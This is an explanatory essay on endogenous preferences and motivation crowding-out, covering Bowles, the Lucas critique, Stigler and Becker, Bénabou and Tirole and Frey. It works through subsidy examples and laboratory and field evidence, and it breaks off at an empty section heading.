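# Endogenous preferences and motivation crowding-out: do incentives and institutions change what people value?

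## What a policy-invariant taste is and why it matters

A policy-invariant taste is a preference that stays the same when a policy, price or institution changes. Economists rely on such tastes whenever they use people's past behaviour to forecast how they will respond to a new tax, fine or law. The forecast works only if something carries over from the old situation to the new one, and in most of economics that is what people want. Since the early 1970s, some economists and psychologists have doubted that preferences are this stable. They study endogenous preferences, which people learn under an institution and keep after it has gone, and motivation crowding-out, in which a payment or penalty weakens a person's other reasons for doing something.

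In *Endogenous Preferences*, a survey of how markets and other economic institutions affect people's values, Bowles (1998) argued that economists who ignore these effects can neither predict a policy's results accurately nor evaluate them coherently. Prediction suffers because people whose preferences have changed will not respond as they did before. Evaluation suffers because the results can be judged by the preferences people had before the policy or by those they have after it, and the two may lead to different conclusions.

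### Preferences, beliefs and incentives

Bowles defines preferences as reasons for behaviour, meaning attributes of a person that, together with her beliefs and capacities, account for what she does in a given situation. Someone takes an aspirin because she dislikes pain (a preference) and believes that the pill is an aspirin and that aspirin relieves pain. If she reads that the pills do not work and stops taking them, she has changed her behaviour without changing her preferences.

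This definition is broad, covering moral commitments, habits and addictions as well as a liking for ice cream. Bowles also requires a preference to last long enough to explain behaviour at different times and in different situations.

*Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2012), a review of fifty experiments, defines an incentive as an intervention that changes the economic costs or benefits of an activity in order to influence behaviour. Subsidies, fines and bonuses are incentives. Social preferences are motives such as altruism, fairness, reciprocity and duty, which lead people to help others at a cost to themselves. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes include motives that have little to do with the other person's welfare. For example, someone may help the homeless for the pleasure of giving, or obey a norm because of the kind of person she would like to be. Intrinsic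 motivation is the wish to do something for its own sake or because it is right, rather than for a reward. It overlaps with social preferences but is broader, since a child who paints for fun is intrinsically motivated but isn't helping anyone.

Incentives can change people's beliefs as well as their preferences. A tax authority that announces stiff penalties for underpayment may lead the public to conclude that cheating is common, and more people may then cheat. The penalty has changed what taxpayers believe about each other, but perhaps not what they value. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes leave such cases out of their review.

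### What has to stay fixed for a forecast to work

The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo, a founder of modern econometrics (the statistical study of economic data), distinguished two purposes for building an economic model, one resembling astronomy and the other planning. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) reproduces a 1943 passage in which the planner studies how the economy worked in the past because he thinks that "certain elements of the old system will remain invariant".

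Haavelmo called this quality autonomy, a term he took from his teacher Ragnar Frisch. Heckman and Pinto (2023), in *Econometric Causality*, explain it as a relation's property of holding steady when its inputs change. In Haavelmo's example, a driver on a flat, dry road measures how a car's top speed depends on the position of the accelerator. That relation has a low degree of autonomy because, however accurate the measurements, it would fail as soon as some part of the engine wore out. The laws of friction and thermodynamics would still hold, so their autonomy is high.

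In 1962 the economist Leonid Hurwicz defined the same idea. According to the restatement in *Structural VAR's* (Sims 2002), a model is structural if economists can use it to predict the effect of an intervention. They must know which part of the model the intervention changes, and the model must describe behaviour accurately once that part is changed. Heckman (2023) stresses in *Econometric Causality*, a set of lecture slides, that structural parameters are invariant to a class of interventions and not necessarily to all interventions. A person's generosity may stay the same when the price of bread rises but change when her employer starts paying for good deeds, so it makes little sense to ask whether a taste is invariant without specifying the interventions.

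Sims also complains that economists now often call a model structural merely because its parameters have a behavioural meaning. This matters for social preferences because an economist can estimate a parameter, label it "altruism" and treat it as deep, meaning that it does not change when policy changes. A parameter with that label can still change with policy.

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Lucas used this reasoning to criticise the large statistical models with which economists then compared policies. Forecasters estimated how consumption, investment and wages had responded to past events, then ran the same equations under a new policy. Lucas objected that the equations summarise people's decisions, which depend on what they expect, and that their expectations depend on policy. A new policy will therefore change the equations. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

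One of Lucas's examples was a tax credit for firms that buy new equipment. A firm that thinks the credit is permanent has no reason to hurry, while a firm that expects it to end soon will buy now. The best forecasts of the time treated every credit as permanent. Lucas calculated that a credit typically absent for five years and then available for one would have about 4.5 times the effect such a forecast implied, although he thought a more realistic treatment of investment delays would lower the figure somewhat. He made a similar argument about inflation. Past data may show output rising with inflation, but a government that permanently raises inflation will get no lasting increase in output once people expect the higher rate.

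In both examples, people's expectations change but what they want does not. Lucas expected a parameter reflecting technology and people's willingness to work more today in exchange for working less tomorrow to be "reasonably stable" over time and across economies at a similar level of development. The natural response to his critique was to build models on tastes and technology, in the hope that policy changes would not alter them. Bowles and Polanía Reyes (2009), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, an early version of their review, challenged that hope. They applied the logic of the Lucas critique to preferences, because a policy can change what people want as well as what they expect.

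Haavelmo allowed for something like this in the 1940s. A shopper may know exactly what she would buy at each possible price, but find that acting on one of these plans changes the plans she has for the next price change. Her past purchases would then not lie on any single demand curve. Haavelmo suggested adding more variables, such as the position from which she started, and looking for a stable relation between position and plans. He thought the only way to find out whether such a relation existed was to try.

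### A subsidy that backfires

A small calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose that a villager decides how much work, a, to contribute to a common project, such as repairing a path. Her cost is a²/2. At this cost, a little more work costs her a per unit, so each further unit is harder than the last. She gains 1 from the project for every unit she contributes, and she cares about contributing to the extent of a further 2 per unit. What the other villagers do affects how good the path is, but it does not enter into her choice. She works up to the point where the extra cost equals the extra benefit:

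a = 1 + 2 = 3.

The village council now offers a subsidy of 1 per unit. If her caring stays at 2, she will contribute 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, and this is the forecast that a conventional economist would make. Suppose instead that the subsidy cuts her caring to 0.5, perhaps because the work now feels like a badly paid job. Then

a = 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5.

The council pays out 2.5 in subsidies and gets half a unit less work than it had for nothing.

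The conventional forecast depends on separability, the assumption that an incentive adds to a person's other motives without changing them. Under separability, the response to a subsidy does not depend on how much a person cares. A neighbour who cares nothing for the project would go from 1 to 2, and the villager would go from 3 to 4. If the subsidy makes people care less, the neighbour still goes from 1 to 2, since he didn't care to begin with, but the villager drops from 3 to 2.5. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes trace the assumption back to John Stuart Mill, who wanted political economists to consider people only as beings who desire wealth. They think the assumption is harmless for a choice between apples and oranges but misleading where social preferences matter.

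Crowding-out means that an incentive's total effect is smaller than its effect through costs and benefits alone. The incentive doesn't have to backfire. If the villager's caring had fallen to 1.5, she would have contributed 3.5, and the subsidy would have worked half as well as the council expected. Her contribution falls below the original 3 only if her caring drops below 1. Crowding-in is the opposite. If the subsidy raised her caring to 2.5, she would contribute 4.5.

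Researchers can't observe caring directly, so Bowles and Polanía-Reyes work out what an incentive should do under separability, compare this with what people did, and attribute the difference to a change in social preferences. With this method, a change in beliefs can look like a change in preferences. A contribution of 3.5 fits a villager whose caring has fallen from 2 to 1.5, but it fits equally well a villager who cares as much as ever and now believes that each unit of work brings her only 0.5 from the project. Distinguishing the two requires evidence beyond the contribution itself.

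### Three games

Much of the evidence comes from laboratory games that people play for real money, usually with strangers. The sums below are illustrations.

In the dictator game, one player receives $10 and decides how much to give to another. A player who wants only money gives nothing. According to Bowles and Polanía Reyes, more than 60 per cent of players typically give something, and the average gift is about a fifth of the money, or about $2 in this example. Since the recipient cannot respond, the giver doesn't need to guess what anyone else will do, which makes this the simplest of the games to interpret.

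The trust game adds a second move. An investor with $10 sends $5 to a trustee, and the experimenter triples it to $15. If the trustee sends back $7, the investor ends with $12 and the trustee with $8. A trustee who wanted only money would keep everything, and an investor who foresaw this would send nothing, leaving them with $10 and $0. The amount the trustee returns reflects fairness, reciprocity or some similar motive. The amount the investor sends is harder to interpret, because it may reflect generosity or a belief that the trustee is honest.

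A public goods game has the same structure as the village path. Four players have $10 each and can put any part of it into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among them. Each dollar in the pot returns only 50 cents to the player who contributed it. If all four contribute everything, each ends with $20, and if nobody contributes, each keeps $10. If one player contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, that player ends with $25 and the others with $15 each. Many people contribute more when others do, which economists call conditional cooperation, so an incentive may change contributions by changing how much players expect others to contribute.

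People may not behave outside the laboratory as they do in such games. Bowles and Polanía Reyes write that it would be a mistake to infer from the dictator game that most people would hand money to an anonymous passer-by. They cite an experiment in which people who said they had never given to charity gave a named charity 60 per cent of their money. Participants also know that a researcher is watching. Comparing a game with an incentive to the same game without one removes part of this difficulty, because the researcher is watching in both, but Bowles and Polanía Reyes concede that nobody can tell whether the remaining differences from ordinary life bias tests of separability.

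### Changes that reverse and changes that last

Now suppose the council withdraws its subsidy. If the villager's caring returns to 2, she goes back to contributing 3, and the council has lost little. If her caring remains at 0.5, she contributes only 1.5, half of what she gave before the subsidy.

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes use their own experience to explain the difference between state-dependent and endogenous preferences. Both ate far more pasta after moving to Italy. They may have been following local custom, or they may have come to like pasta more. If they go back to arepas and potatoes when they return to Bogotá or Santa Fe, their taste for pasta was state-dependent, meaning that they had a fixed set of motives and living in Italy activated some of them. If they keep eating pasta at home, their preferences were endogenous, because they acquired the taste in Italy and kept it after leaving.

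The test is hard to apply to incentives because lasting preferences form slowly, often in youth, and an experiment that lasts an afternoon will rarely capture how they form. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes therefore count an effect that outlives its incentive as consistent with endogenous preferences, and admit that other explanations are usually possible. If preferences are state-dependent, a forecaster needs to know which situations bring out which motives, whereas if they are endogenous, she needs to know how people learn and how long they have lived under the policy.

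A value learner is an AI system that infers what people want from their choices or feedback and then acts on the inference. It needs the same invariance because it gathers evidence under one set of conditions and acts under another that its own actions helped create. If those actions also change what people want, their earlier choices become a poor guide to what would satisfy them now.

The literature contains four views of what stays fixed, and each would explain the villager's drop from 3 to 2.5 differently. The first is that tastes are fixed and only circumstances change, so she wants what she always wanted, and the subsidy has altered something else, such as what she knows or what her work is worth to her. The second is that incentives change which motives are active, so she still cares about the village, but that concern affects her choices less while she is being paid. The third is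 that institutions teach lasting preferences, so she may be learning to care less, and will go on caring less when the payments stop. The fourth is that people construct their preferences when they choose, so she may never have had a settled degree of caring for the subsidy to reduce.

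## The view that tastes are fixed and only circumstances change

On one account, the subsidy did not change the villager's tastes. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, made the best-known case for treating tastes as stable over time and similar among people. The title is a Latin proverb, "there is no disputing about tastes", which economists usually took to mean that they had nothing left to explain once they had traced a difference in behaviour to a difference in tastes. Stigler and Becker thought economists who did this stopped looking for explanations too early. An economist who assumes that tastes neither change nor differ much has to keep looking for a difference in prices or incomes, and they expected that search to explain more.

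They conceded that nobody could prove the hypothesis directly and that anyone could list behaviour it did not yet explain. They wanted economists to judge it by its results, so they tried to explain four kinds of behaviour that seemed to require changing tastes (addiction, habit, responses to advertising, and fashion) without assuming that tastes change.

### Music, heroin and consumption capital

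Their argument separates what people buy from what they ultimately want. A household buys goods and combines them with time and skill to produce "commodities" such as health, prestige or the enjoyment of music. Only the commodities, Z, enter its utility function, which represents how much it wants each possible outcome:

U = U(Z₁, …, Zₘ), with Zᵢ = fᵢ(Xᵢ, tᵢ, S, Yᵢ).

The production function fᵢ gives Zᵢ, the amount of commodity i that the household produces from market goods Xᵢ, time tᵢ, skills and other human capital S, and other inputs Yᵢ. The commodity isn't sold in a market, but it has a shadow price, which is what the household must give up to produce one more unit. The shadow price can change even if the prices of market goods stay the same.

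The economist Alfred Marshall had observed that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker described the same man with a utility function that never changes, U(M, Z), where M is music appreciation and Z is everything else. In period j,

M_j = M(t_j, S_j) and S_j = h(M_{j−1}, M_{j−2}, …, E_j).

Here t is time spent listening, E is education, and S is a stock of musical skill, which Stigler and Becker call consumption capital. Past appreciation adds to the stock, and a larger stock makes each hour of listening more productive.

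Suppose, using invented numbers, that M = t × S and that an hour of listening costs a woman $20 in lost wages. At first S is 1, so a unit of appreciation costs her $20, and she listens for two hours a week. After a year of concerts S has risen to 2, so an hour gives her two units at $10 each. If halving the price quadruples the amount she wants, she will listen for four hours and get eight units. Her friends would say she has fallen in love with music, whereas Stigler and Becker would say music has become cheaper for her. If halving the price raises the amount she wants by only about 40 per cent, she will listen for 1.4 hours and get 2.8 units, which is more appreciation in less time.

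This leaves out one part of their calculation. Listening today also builds skill for later, so the full shadow price is

π_j = w/MP_j − A_j,

where w is the wage, MP_j is the extra appreciation from another hour, and A_j is the value of the listening time that today's practice will save in future. A_j shrinks towards zero as life runs out. A young person therefore has a reason to listen that goes beyond present enjoyment.

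Stigler and Becker apply the same model to heroin with one sign reversed, so that past use lowers the stock. Each dose then produces less euphoria, which raises the price of a unit of euphoria. Suppose the stock halves, so that each unit takes twice as many doses, and a user responds by wanting only 30 per cent less euphoria. Someone who took 10 doses a week to get 10 units will now take 14 doses to get 7. He uses more heroin and gets less euphoria, though his tastes have not changed. On this account, people become addicted because their demand for euphoria responds little to its price, and a tax on the drug will take addicts' money without reducing their use much. Stigler and Becker also concluded that a user who accurately foresaw the damage and took heroin anyway would be worse off if someone prevented him. That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that heroin does not change his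 tastes.

Stigler and Becker treated advertising in a similar way. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith had argued that its central function was to create desires. They replied that it changes what buyers believe, rightly or wrongly, about what a product will do for them. If an advertisement convinces someone that one bracelet brings as much prestige as two did before, it has halved the price of prestige. They also used the idea of capital to explain why older people adapt less than the young to a changing economy. Older people have more skills suited to the old conditions and fewer years in which to profit from new skills.

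The same explanation could apply to the pasta that Bowles and Polanía-Reyes ate in Italy. If they kept eating it at home, they may have either acquired a taste for it or learned to cook it well. Survey evidence on music also has two possible explanations. *Demand*, a handbook chapter on the arts, cites Italian data in which people who took part in musical activities listened to all kinds of music, while non-musicians listened selectively to popular music. Skill may have widened the musicians' listening, but people with wide tastes may also be more likely to take up an instrument.

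### Becker's extended preferences

In the 1977 essay, experience makes people better or worse at producing what they want. Becker later put the past directly into the utility function. In *Rational Addiction* (1988), he and Kevin Murphy wrote a person's utility at time t as

u(t) = u[y(t), c(t), S(t)],

where c is consumption of an addictive good, y is consumption of another good, and S measures past consumption of c. A cigarette can be worth more to a smoker with a large S than to a beginner with none, even if both have the same function u. Becker and Murphy used the model to explain binges and abrupt withdrawals, and to show how even a temporary period of stress could lead to a permanent addiction.

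In *Accounting for Tastes*, Becker (1996) distinguished personal capital, the stock of influences from a person's own past experiences, from social capital, the stock of influences from other people. A utility function that includes both stocks describes what economists call extended preferences. It can represent a teenager who smokes because her friends do, or a man who keeps up a tradition because he grew up with it.

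Becker's language changed too. In 1977 he and Stigler had called unstable tastes a crutch for economists whose analysis had bogged down. In *Habits, Addictions, and Traditions*, a working paper he later included in the book, Becker wrote of the past's influence on "the formation of present preferences" and of parents' influence on their children's. A person's ranking of a cigarette against a sandwich can therefore change with experience, while the function that connects the ranking to the stocks stays fixed.

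This brings Becker closer to Bowles than the slogan of fixed tastes suggests, since both can expect an institution to have a lasting effect on what people choose. If the villager still cares only 0.5 about the path after the council withdraws its subsidy, Bowles would suspect that she has learned a new preference, while an economist following Becker could say that the subsidy ran down her stock of social capital. We therefore can't tell which explanation is right just from seeing that the effect outlasts the incentive. Even under Becker's version, the council's forecast would be unreliable unless the council knew how subsidies affect the stock. It is also a separate question whether the utility function itself stays the same when policy changes.

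### Rewards that bring bad news

Capital takes time to build up or run down, but a person can draw a conclusion from a reward as soon as someone offers it. Bénabou and Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, used such conclusions to explain crowding-out among people whose preferences do not change.

In their model, a principal (a parent, teacher or manager) wants an agent (a child, pupil or worker) to do a task. If the agent makes the effort, he succeeds with probability θ. Success is worth V to him, and the principal adds a bonus b. The effort will cost him c in time and tedium. The principal knows c, but the agent has only an impression of it, σ, perhaps from friends or from having started the work. He makes the effort if

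θ(V + b) ≥ E(c | σ, b),

where the right-hand side is the cost he expects, given his impression and the bonus. The bonus appears on both sides because it pays him more and also tells him something about the task.

The agent can learn about the task from the size of the bonus, because the principal sets it using what she knows. If she knows the task is unpleasant, she will worry that he has heard this too, and will offer more to be safe. If she knows it is pleasant, she can expect him to be willing and offer less. The agent understands this, so he takes a large bonus as a sign that the task is unpleasant.

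Suppose a boy values finishing a mathematics book at 10, is sure he can finish it, and expects the tedium of reading it to count 8 against that. He would read it without a reward. His mother offers him a reward he values at 5, and he concludes that the book must be duller than he thought and raises his estimate of the tedium to 13. He still reads it, because 10 + 5 exceeds 13. When she offers nothing for the next book in the series, he refuses to read it, unless the first was less dull than he feared. He still values mathematics and dislikes tedium as much as he did before.

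Bénabou and Tirole proved that this pattern holds generally in their model. Among the bonuses a principal would actually offer for a given task, a larger one makes the agent more likely to work now but lowers his opinion of the task, and that lower opinion persists. They had in mind experiments like one by the psychologist Edward Deci, in which students paid to work on a puzzle later played with it less in their free time than unpaid students did. The model explains a drop after payment stops better than it explains the villager's immediate drop from 3 to 2.5. It does allow an immediate drop in some related activity. For example, a teenager whose parents threaten to punish smoking may infer that smoking is attractive and be more tempted to smoke when they can't catch him.

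The same result holds when the principal knows more than the agent about his ability. A manager who offers a worker a large bonus for passing an exam may reveal that she doubts he will pass. In both cases, crowding-out requires that the principal know something the agent does not, and that she be more inclined to offer rewards when that information is bad. If she is more inclined to offer them when it is good, rewards strengthen motivation instead, which is called crowding-in. Bénabou and Tirole therefore expected rewards to do more harm in education, health and new occupations than in standardised jobs, where workers already know what the work involves.

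Their model also implies that comparing rewards with results outside the laboratory can be misleading. Principals pay most where people are least willing to work, so large rewards may accompany low effort even when every reward increases effort.

### Payments that blur a good deed

A blood bank probably knows no more than a donor does about whether giving blood is worth his while. For voluntary acts like this, Bénabou and Tirole, in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), proposed another explanation, in which payment confuses other people about why someone is doing good. A person chooses how much to contribute, a, so as to maximise

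(v_a + v_y·y)a − C(a) + μ_a E(v_a | a, y) − μ_y E(v_y | a, y).

Her intrinsic motive is v_a, the value she places on contributing. Her extrinsic motive is v_y·y, where v_y is how much she cares about money and y is the reward per unit. C(a) is the cost of contributing. The last two terms represent her concern for her reputation. Observers cannot see v_a or v_y, so they estimate both from her contribution and the reward on offer. She puts weight μ_a on being thought public-spirited and weight μ_y on not being thought greedy. Both weights rise with the number of people who will hear what she did.

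When there is no reward, a large contribution is good evidence of public spirit. Once there is one, it could also come from someone who likes money. Bénabou and Tirole assumed that v_a and v_y follow bell-shaped distributions, and for the case in which the two are unrelated they derived the weight that observers place on a contribution as evidence of public spirit:

ρ(y) = 1 / (1 + θ²y²),

where θ now stands for the spread of people's attitudes to money divided by the spread of their public spirit. If C(a) = ka²/2 and nobody minds looking greedy, the average contribution is

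(average v_a + y × average v_y)/k + μ_a ρ(y).

In one example, they set k at 1, the average v_a at 4, the average v_y at 3, μ_a at 44 and θ at 0.2. With no reward, the average contribution is 4 + 44 = 48. A reward of 5 adds 15 through self-interest but halves ρ, which removes 22 of the 44 that came from reputation, so the average falls to 41. At a reward of 15, almost none of the reputational part is left to lose, and the average is 53.4. The small reward lowers contributions and the large one raises them, although nobody's v_a, v_y or μ_a changes.

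The villager fits easily into this scheme. Suppose 0.5 of the 2 per unit that looked like caring comes from concern for the village and 1.5 from her neighbours' good opinion. A subsidy that removes the second part takes her from 3 to 2.5.

Bénabou and Tirole thought a Swedish experiment on blood donation strikingly matched their predictions. Mellström and Johannesson had asked 238 people whether they would join a donor programme. Among women, 52 per cent agreed without payment, 30 per cent when offered about $7, and 53 per cent when they could give the money to a cancer charity. The figures for men were 28, 37 and 33 per cent, and the rise with payment was not statistically significant. Bénabou and Tirole's model predicts this pattern if women care more than men about appearing compassionate, but they assumed that difference without measuring it. A woman who found it distasteful to sell her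 blood might also have refused the money and accepted the charity option.

### Paying people in public and in private

If payment weakens motivation by spoiling a person's image, it should do so more when other people are watching. A laboratory experiment called Click for Charity, published in 2009, tested this with 161 Princeton undergraduates. Each student could spend up to five minutes pressing the X and Z keys alternately. The researchers gave a charity one cent for each of the first 200 pairs of presses and progressively less after that. They also offered some students the same amount for themselves. Some students worked in private, while others had to tell the room at the end which charity they had worked for, whether they had also earned money, and how much. The researchers assigned all of these conditions at random.

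Among students working for the American Red Cross, those in private averaged 517 pairs without pay and 737 with it. Those in public averaged 900 without pay and 814 with it, a fall too small to distinguish from chance. Payment therefore increased effort only when nobody was watching, and the difference between its effects in private and in public was statistically significant. A separate group of 26 students, paid well to press as fast as they could, averaged 1,290 pairs, so the students in public had not simply reached their physical limit.

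The researchers found a similar pattern among 151 people on exercise bikes at an MIT gym. Payment led people to cycle about half a mile farther in a private room but no farther in view of others. This evidence is weaker because the researchers introduced payment only in the last weeks of the study instead of assigning it at random.

These results support the image explanation, and those from the private condition count against the view that payment always destroys the wish to help. But payment may have slightly reduced the students' concern for the Red Cross in private too, with the money more than making up for it. The results for an unpopular cause fit the image explanation less well. Other students worked for the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights lobby that most Princeton students disliked. If they were embarrassed to help it, unpaid students should have worked less in public than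 in private, but the researchers found no significant difference. Payment should also have given embarrassed students an excuse to work harder in public, unless they were equally worried about looking greedy, but it had no detectable effect there. The researchers suggested that students felt obliged to do some minimum amount of work whatever the cause.

### Can a flexible stock explain anything?

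In a critical commentary with the same title as Stigler and Becker's essay, *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Callahan (2001) pointed out that someone who liked chocolate ice cream last year and vanilla this year would ordinarily say that her tastes had changed. Stigler and Becker can always reply that her stock of vanilla-appreciation capital has grown. If nobody can observe that stock except through the ice cream she buys, the claim that her tastes are stable is a matter of definition.

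Stigler and Becker saw the danger but thought it was greater for theories that let tastes change. They wrote that changing tastes bring "endless degrees of freedom", whereas their own theory explains all changes in behaviour through prices and incomes. Under their theory, people must want less of a commodity when its shadow price rises. Economists also can't adjust the stock of consumption capital to fit the behaviour they observe, because only past consumption, education and similar investments can change it.

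These restrictions are real but looser than they sound. Exposure may raise the stock, as with music, or lower it, as with heroin. In the invented examples above, rising use could come from a growing stock and a demand that responds strongly to price, or from a shrinking stock and a demand that responds weakly. Stigler and Becker proposed distinguishing the two by measuring how people respond when the prices of the inputs change. If a person's tastes are fixed, that would show which kind of addiction she has, but it would not show that her tastes are fixed. Testing that would require a measure of the stock that does not depend on consumption, such as a test of how well the concert-goer can follow a symphony. If her listening doubled while her skill stayed the same, that would count against the 1977 explanation.

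Such a measure is harder to imagine for social preferences. Dabbs (2021), in *Virtue Non Est Disputandum?*, followed Becker and modelled virtue as human capital, a tool rather than a taste. On this view, a fine that makes people less honest has reduced their capital and left their tastes unchanged, but a government would find their behaviour just as hard to predict as if their tastes had changed.

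The two models by Bénabou and Tirole are easier to test because they specify when crowding-out should disappear. In one, this happens when the agent knows as much as the principal and so learns nothing from being offered a bonus; in the other, it happens when nobody can see a donor, so her public reputation is not at stake. But Bénabou and Tirole pointed out that the equations for the second model also describe someone who is trying to impress herself. People remember what they did better than why they did it, so a donor who accepts money may later doubt her own generosity. If payment puts people off even when they are alone, an economist can still attribute this to self-image and assume that people's preferences are fixed.

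## The view that incentives change which motives are active

In *The Gift Relationship* (1970), the British social researcher Richard Titmuss argued that paying for blood would undermine the values that lead people to give it, so they would give less or none. The economists Robert Solow and Kenneth Arrow reviewed the book and saw no reason to doubt that a higher price would bring in more blood. In their survey of the evidence, *Motivation Crowding Theory* (2000), Frey and Jegen grant that Titmuss had little to back up his claim. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes point out that economists at the time also had little hard evidence that social preferences affected behaviour, let alone that payment could weaken them.

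Psychologists were finding similar effects in the laboratory, but neither group cited the other. Deci, who ran the puzzle experiments, thought that activities people do for their own sake make them feel competent and free to choose, and that a reward can undermine these feelings. On his account, a student who is paid simply feels less free, whereas Bénabou and Tirole would say the student infers from the payment that the puzzle is dull.

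### A price effect and a crowding effect

The Swiss economist Bruno Frey brought the psychologists' findings into economics as crowding theory. In *From the Price to the Crowding Effect*, Frey (1997) calls crowding-out the only effect that systematically works against the usual effect of a price. He extended the idea from rewards to rules and penalties, and acknowledged that any of these might strengthen motivation instead.

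Frey and Jegen describe an agent who chooses how well to perform, P, when someone else intervenes with a reward or a command of strength E. His benefits are B(P, E) and his costs C(P, E). He does best where a little more effort adds as much to his benefits as to his costs, B_P = C_P, where the subscript means the change caused by a little more P. If E increases, his best performance P* changes by

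dP*/dE = (B_PE − C_PE) / (C_PP − B_PP).

The denominator is positive because each further unit of effort costs more and brings less benefit than the last. In the numerator, −C_PE is the price effect, which is positive because a reward reduces the net cost of extra effort. B_PE is the crowding effect, the change in how much the agent gets out of extra effort for its own sake. Conventional economics assumes it is zero. For the villager, a subsidy of 1 lowers the net cost of each unit of work by 1 and reduces her caring by 1.5. The denominator is 1, so the fraction equals −0.5, which matches the fall in her effort from 3 to 2.5.

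In the equation, B_PE can be positive or negative. Frey and Jegen expect people to lose motivation if they see an intervention as controlling and to gain motivation if they see it as supportive. They describe a patient who kept forgetting her blood-pressure pills despite her doctor's repeated warnings but began taking them when a new doctor asked what time of day would suit her best.

They also expect control to do more harm in a personal relationship, and cite a study of 116 managers in Dutch firms. Closer monitoring by a parent company was associated with longer working hours, while closer monitoring by the manager's own chief executive was associated with shorter hours. But chief executives may have most closely monitored the managers who were already working less.

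### Paying people to accept nuclear waste

Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee looked for crowding-out in a decision that was important to the people making it. In the spring of 1993, they surveyed residents of a Swiss region where the authorities were considering building a nuclear waste repository. Of the 305 respondents, 50.8 per cent said they would accept the repository in their own community. The interviewers then asked again, adding that parliament had decided to compensate all residents of the host community. Acceptance fell to 24.6 per cent.

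Frey and Jegen report that the offers were 2,500, 5,000 or 7,500 Swiss francs per person each year, and that the amount made no significant difference. The largest offer was almost one and a half months of median household income. A second survey of 206 residents, which Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) also describes, showed a smaller fall, from 41.0 to 27.4 per cent.

Residents might have concluded from the money that the site was more dangerous than they had thought. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee checked this by asking whether people saw a link between the size of the payment and the risk, and very few did. That makes the explanation less likely, although people do not always know what changed their minds. Concern for appearances remains a possible explanation, because someone who has just agreed out of civic duty may not want an interviewer to think she can be bought. The survey also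 recorded what people said they would accept, which may differ from how they would vote.

### The presence of a payment and its size

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes assume that people have a range of motives, from spite to self-interest to generosity, and that the situation affects which ones they act on. They compare incentives to presents. Cash would let a friend buy exactly what he wants, yet few economists give their friends cash for the holidays, because cash doesn't show thought.

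They also quote the economist Thomas Schelling, who worked for the White House in the early 1950s. Staff there willingly came back on Saturdays to finish meetings. After the president ordered overtime pay for Saturday work, Saturday meetings virtually disappeared. The staff may have felt less important once they were paid by the hour for the work, but whoever called the meetings may also have wanted to avoid paying overtime.

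Their model gives a citizen who contributes a to a public project the utility

u = φA − g(a) + a(s + λ₀(1 + 1{s>0}λ_c + sλ_m)).

A is everyone's total contribution, φ is what she gains from each unit of it, g(a) is the cost of her own work and s is the subsidy per unit. Her caring in the absence of a subsidy is λ₀. The term 1{s>0} equals 1 if there is any subsidy and 0 if there is none, so λ_c is the proportion by which the mere presence of a subsidy changes her caring. The further change for each unit of subsidy is λ_m. Both are zero under separability, negative when the subsidy crowds out her caring and positive when it crowds it in, as a small fine seems to have done among Colombian villagers sharing a resource. She contributes up to the point where

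g′(a) = φ + s + λ₀(1 + 1{s>0}λ_c + sλ_m),

with g′(a) the cost of a little more work.

For the villager, φ is 1, λ₀ is 2 and g′(a) is a. Her contribution could have fallen from 3 to 2.5 because of categorical crowding-out, which depends on whether she gets a subsidy, or marginal crowding-out, which depends on its size. If λ_c is −0.75 and λ_m is zero, any subsidy cuts her caring to 0.5. With a subsidy of 0.5, she would then contribute 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, which is less than with a subsidy of 1. If λ_m is −0.75 and λ_c is zero, a subsidy of 0.5 cuts her caring only to 1.25, and she contributes 2.75.

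The council therefore needs to know which kind of crowding-out it faces. With categorical crowding-out, it can raise her contribution above 3 by paying more than 1.5 per unit. With this much marginal crowding-out, every increase in the subsidy lowers her contribution further until she no longer cares at all. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes call crowding-out strong when the incentive lowers the contribution overall, as a subsidy of 1 does in both cases.

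Crowding-out should also be greater among people who care more, since λ₀ multiplies both effects. Three experiments that measured people's values separately found this. In one, senior American executives played a trust game in which investors could punish trustees for returning too little. Trustees who had been generous in a dictator game returned less when investors had the option to punish them.

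### Measuring the loss

Bernd Irlenbusch and Gabriele Ruchala ran a public goods game with 192 German students, in which some groups competed for a bonus that went to the highest contributor. A player who cared only about money would have contributed 25 units with no bonus, 30 with a low bonus of 12 and 50 with a high bonus of 60. Contributions actually averaged 37.04, 38.27 and 53.12, so the high bonus worked if judged only by how much players contributed.

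Bowles and Polanía-Reyes compared these averages with what players would have done under separability. They measured social preferences by how much more people gave without a bonus than self-interest required, which was 12.04. Between the low and high bonus, contributions rose by 14.85 while the bonus rose by 48, a slope of 0.31. For self-interested players, the slope would have been 20/48, or 0.42. Marginal crowding-out had therefore reduced the bonus's effect by about 26 per cent.

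They estimated the categorical part by extending the line through the two bonus averages back to a bonus of almost zero, which gives a predicted contribution of 34.55. The observed contribution with no bonus was 37.04. The difference of 2.49 is 21 per cent of 12.04, so on their estimate the mere presence of a bonus removed about a fifth of the social motive.

That last figure depends on assuming a straight line. The excess over self-interest was 12.04 with no bonus, 8.27 with the low one and 3.12 with the high one, and a smooth curve that falls quickly and then flattens would fit all three points without any jump at zero. The evidence that social preferences weakened as the bonus grew is stronger, but because only the top contributor won the bonus, competition between players may have caused some of the decline.

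Other studies also point to a categorical effect. In one experiment, people were less willing to help a stranger load a sofa into a van for a small payment than for nothing, but more willing for a moderate one. Frey and Jegen cite a study of Swiss volunteers in which larger payments were associated with more hours of work, but receiving any payment was associated with about four hours fewer. Volunteers who received the typical payment worked less than they would have for nothing.

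### Bad news, moral disengagement and control aversion

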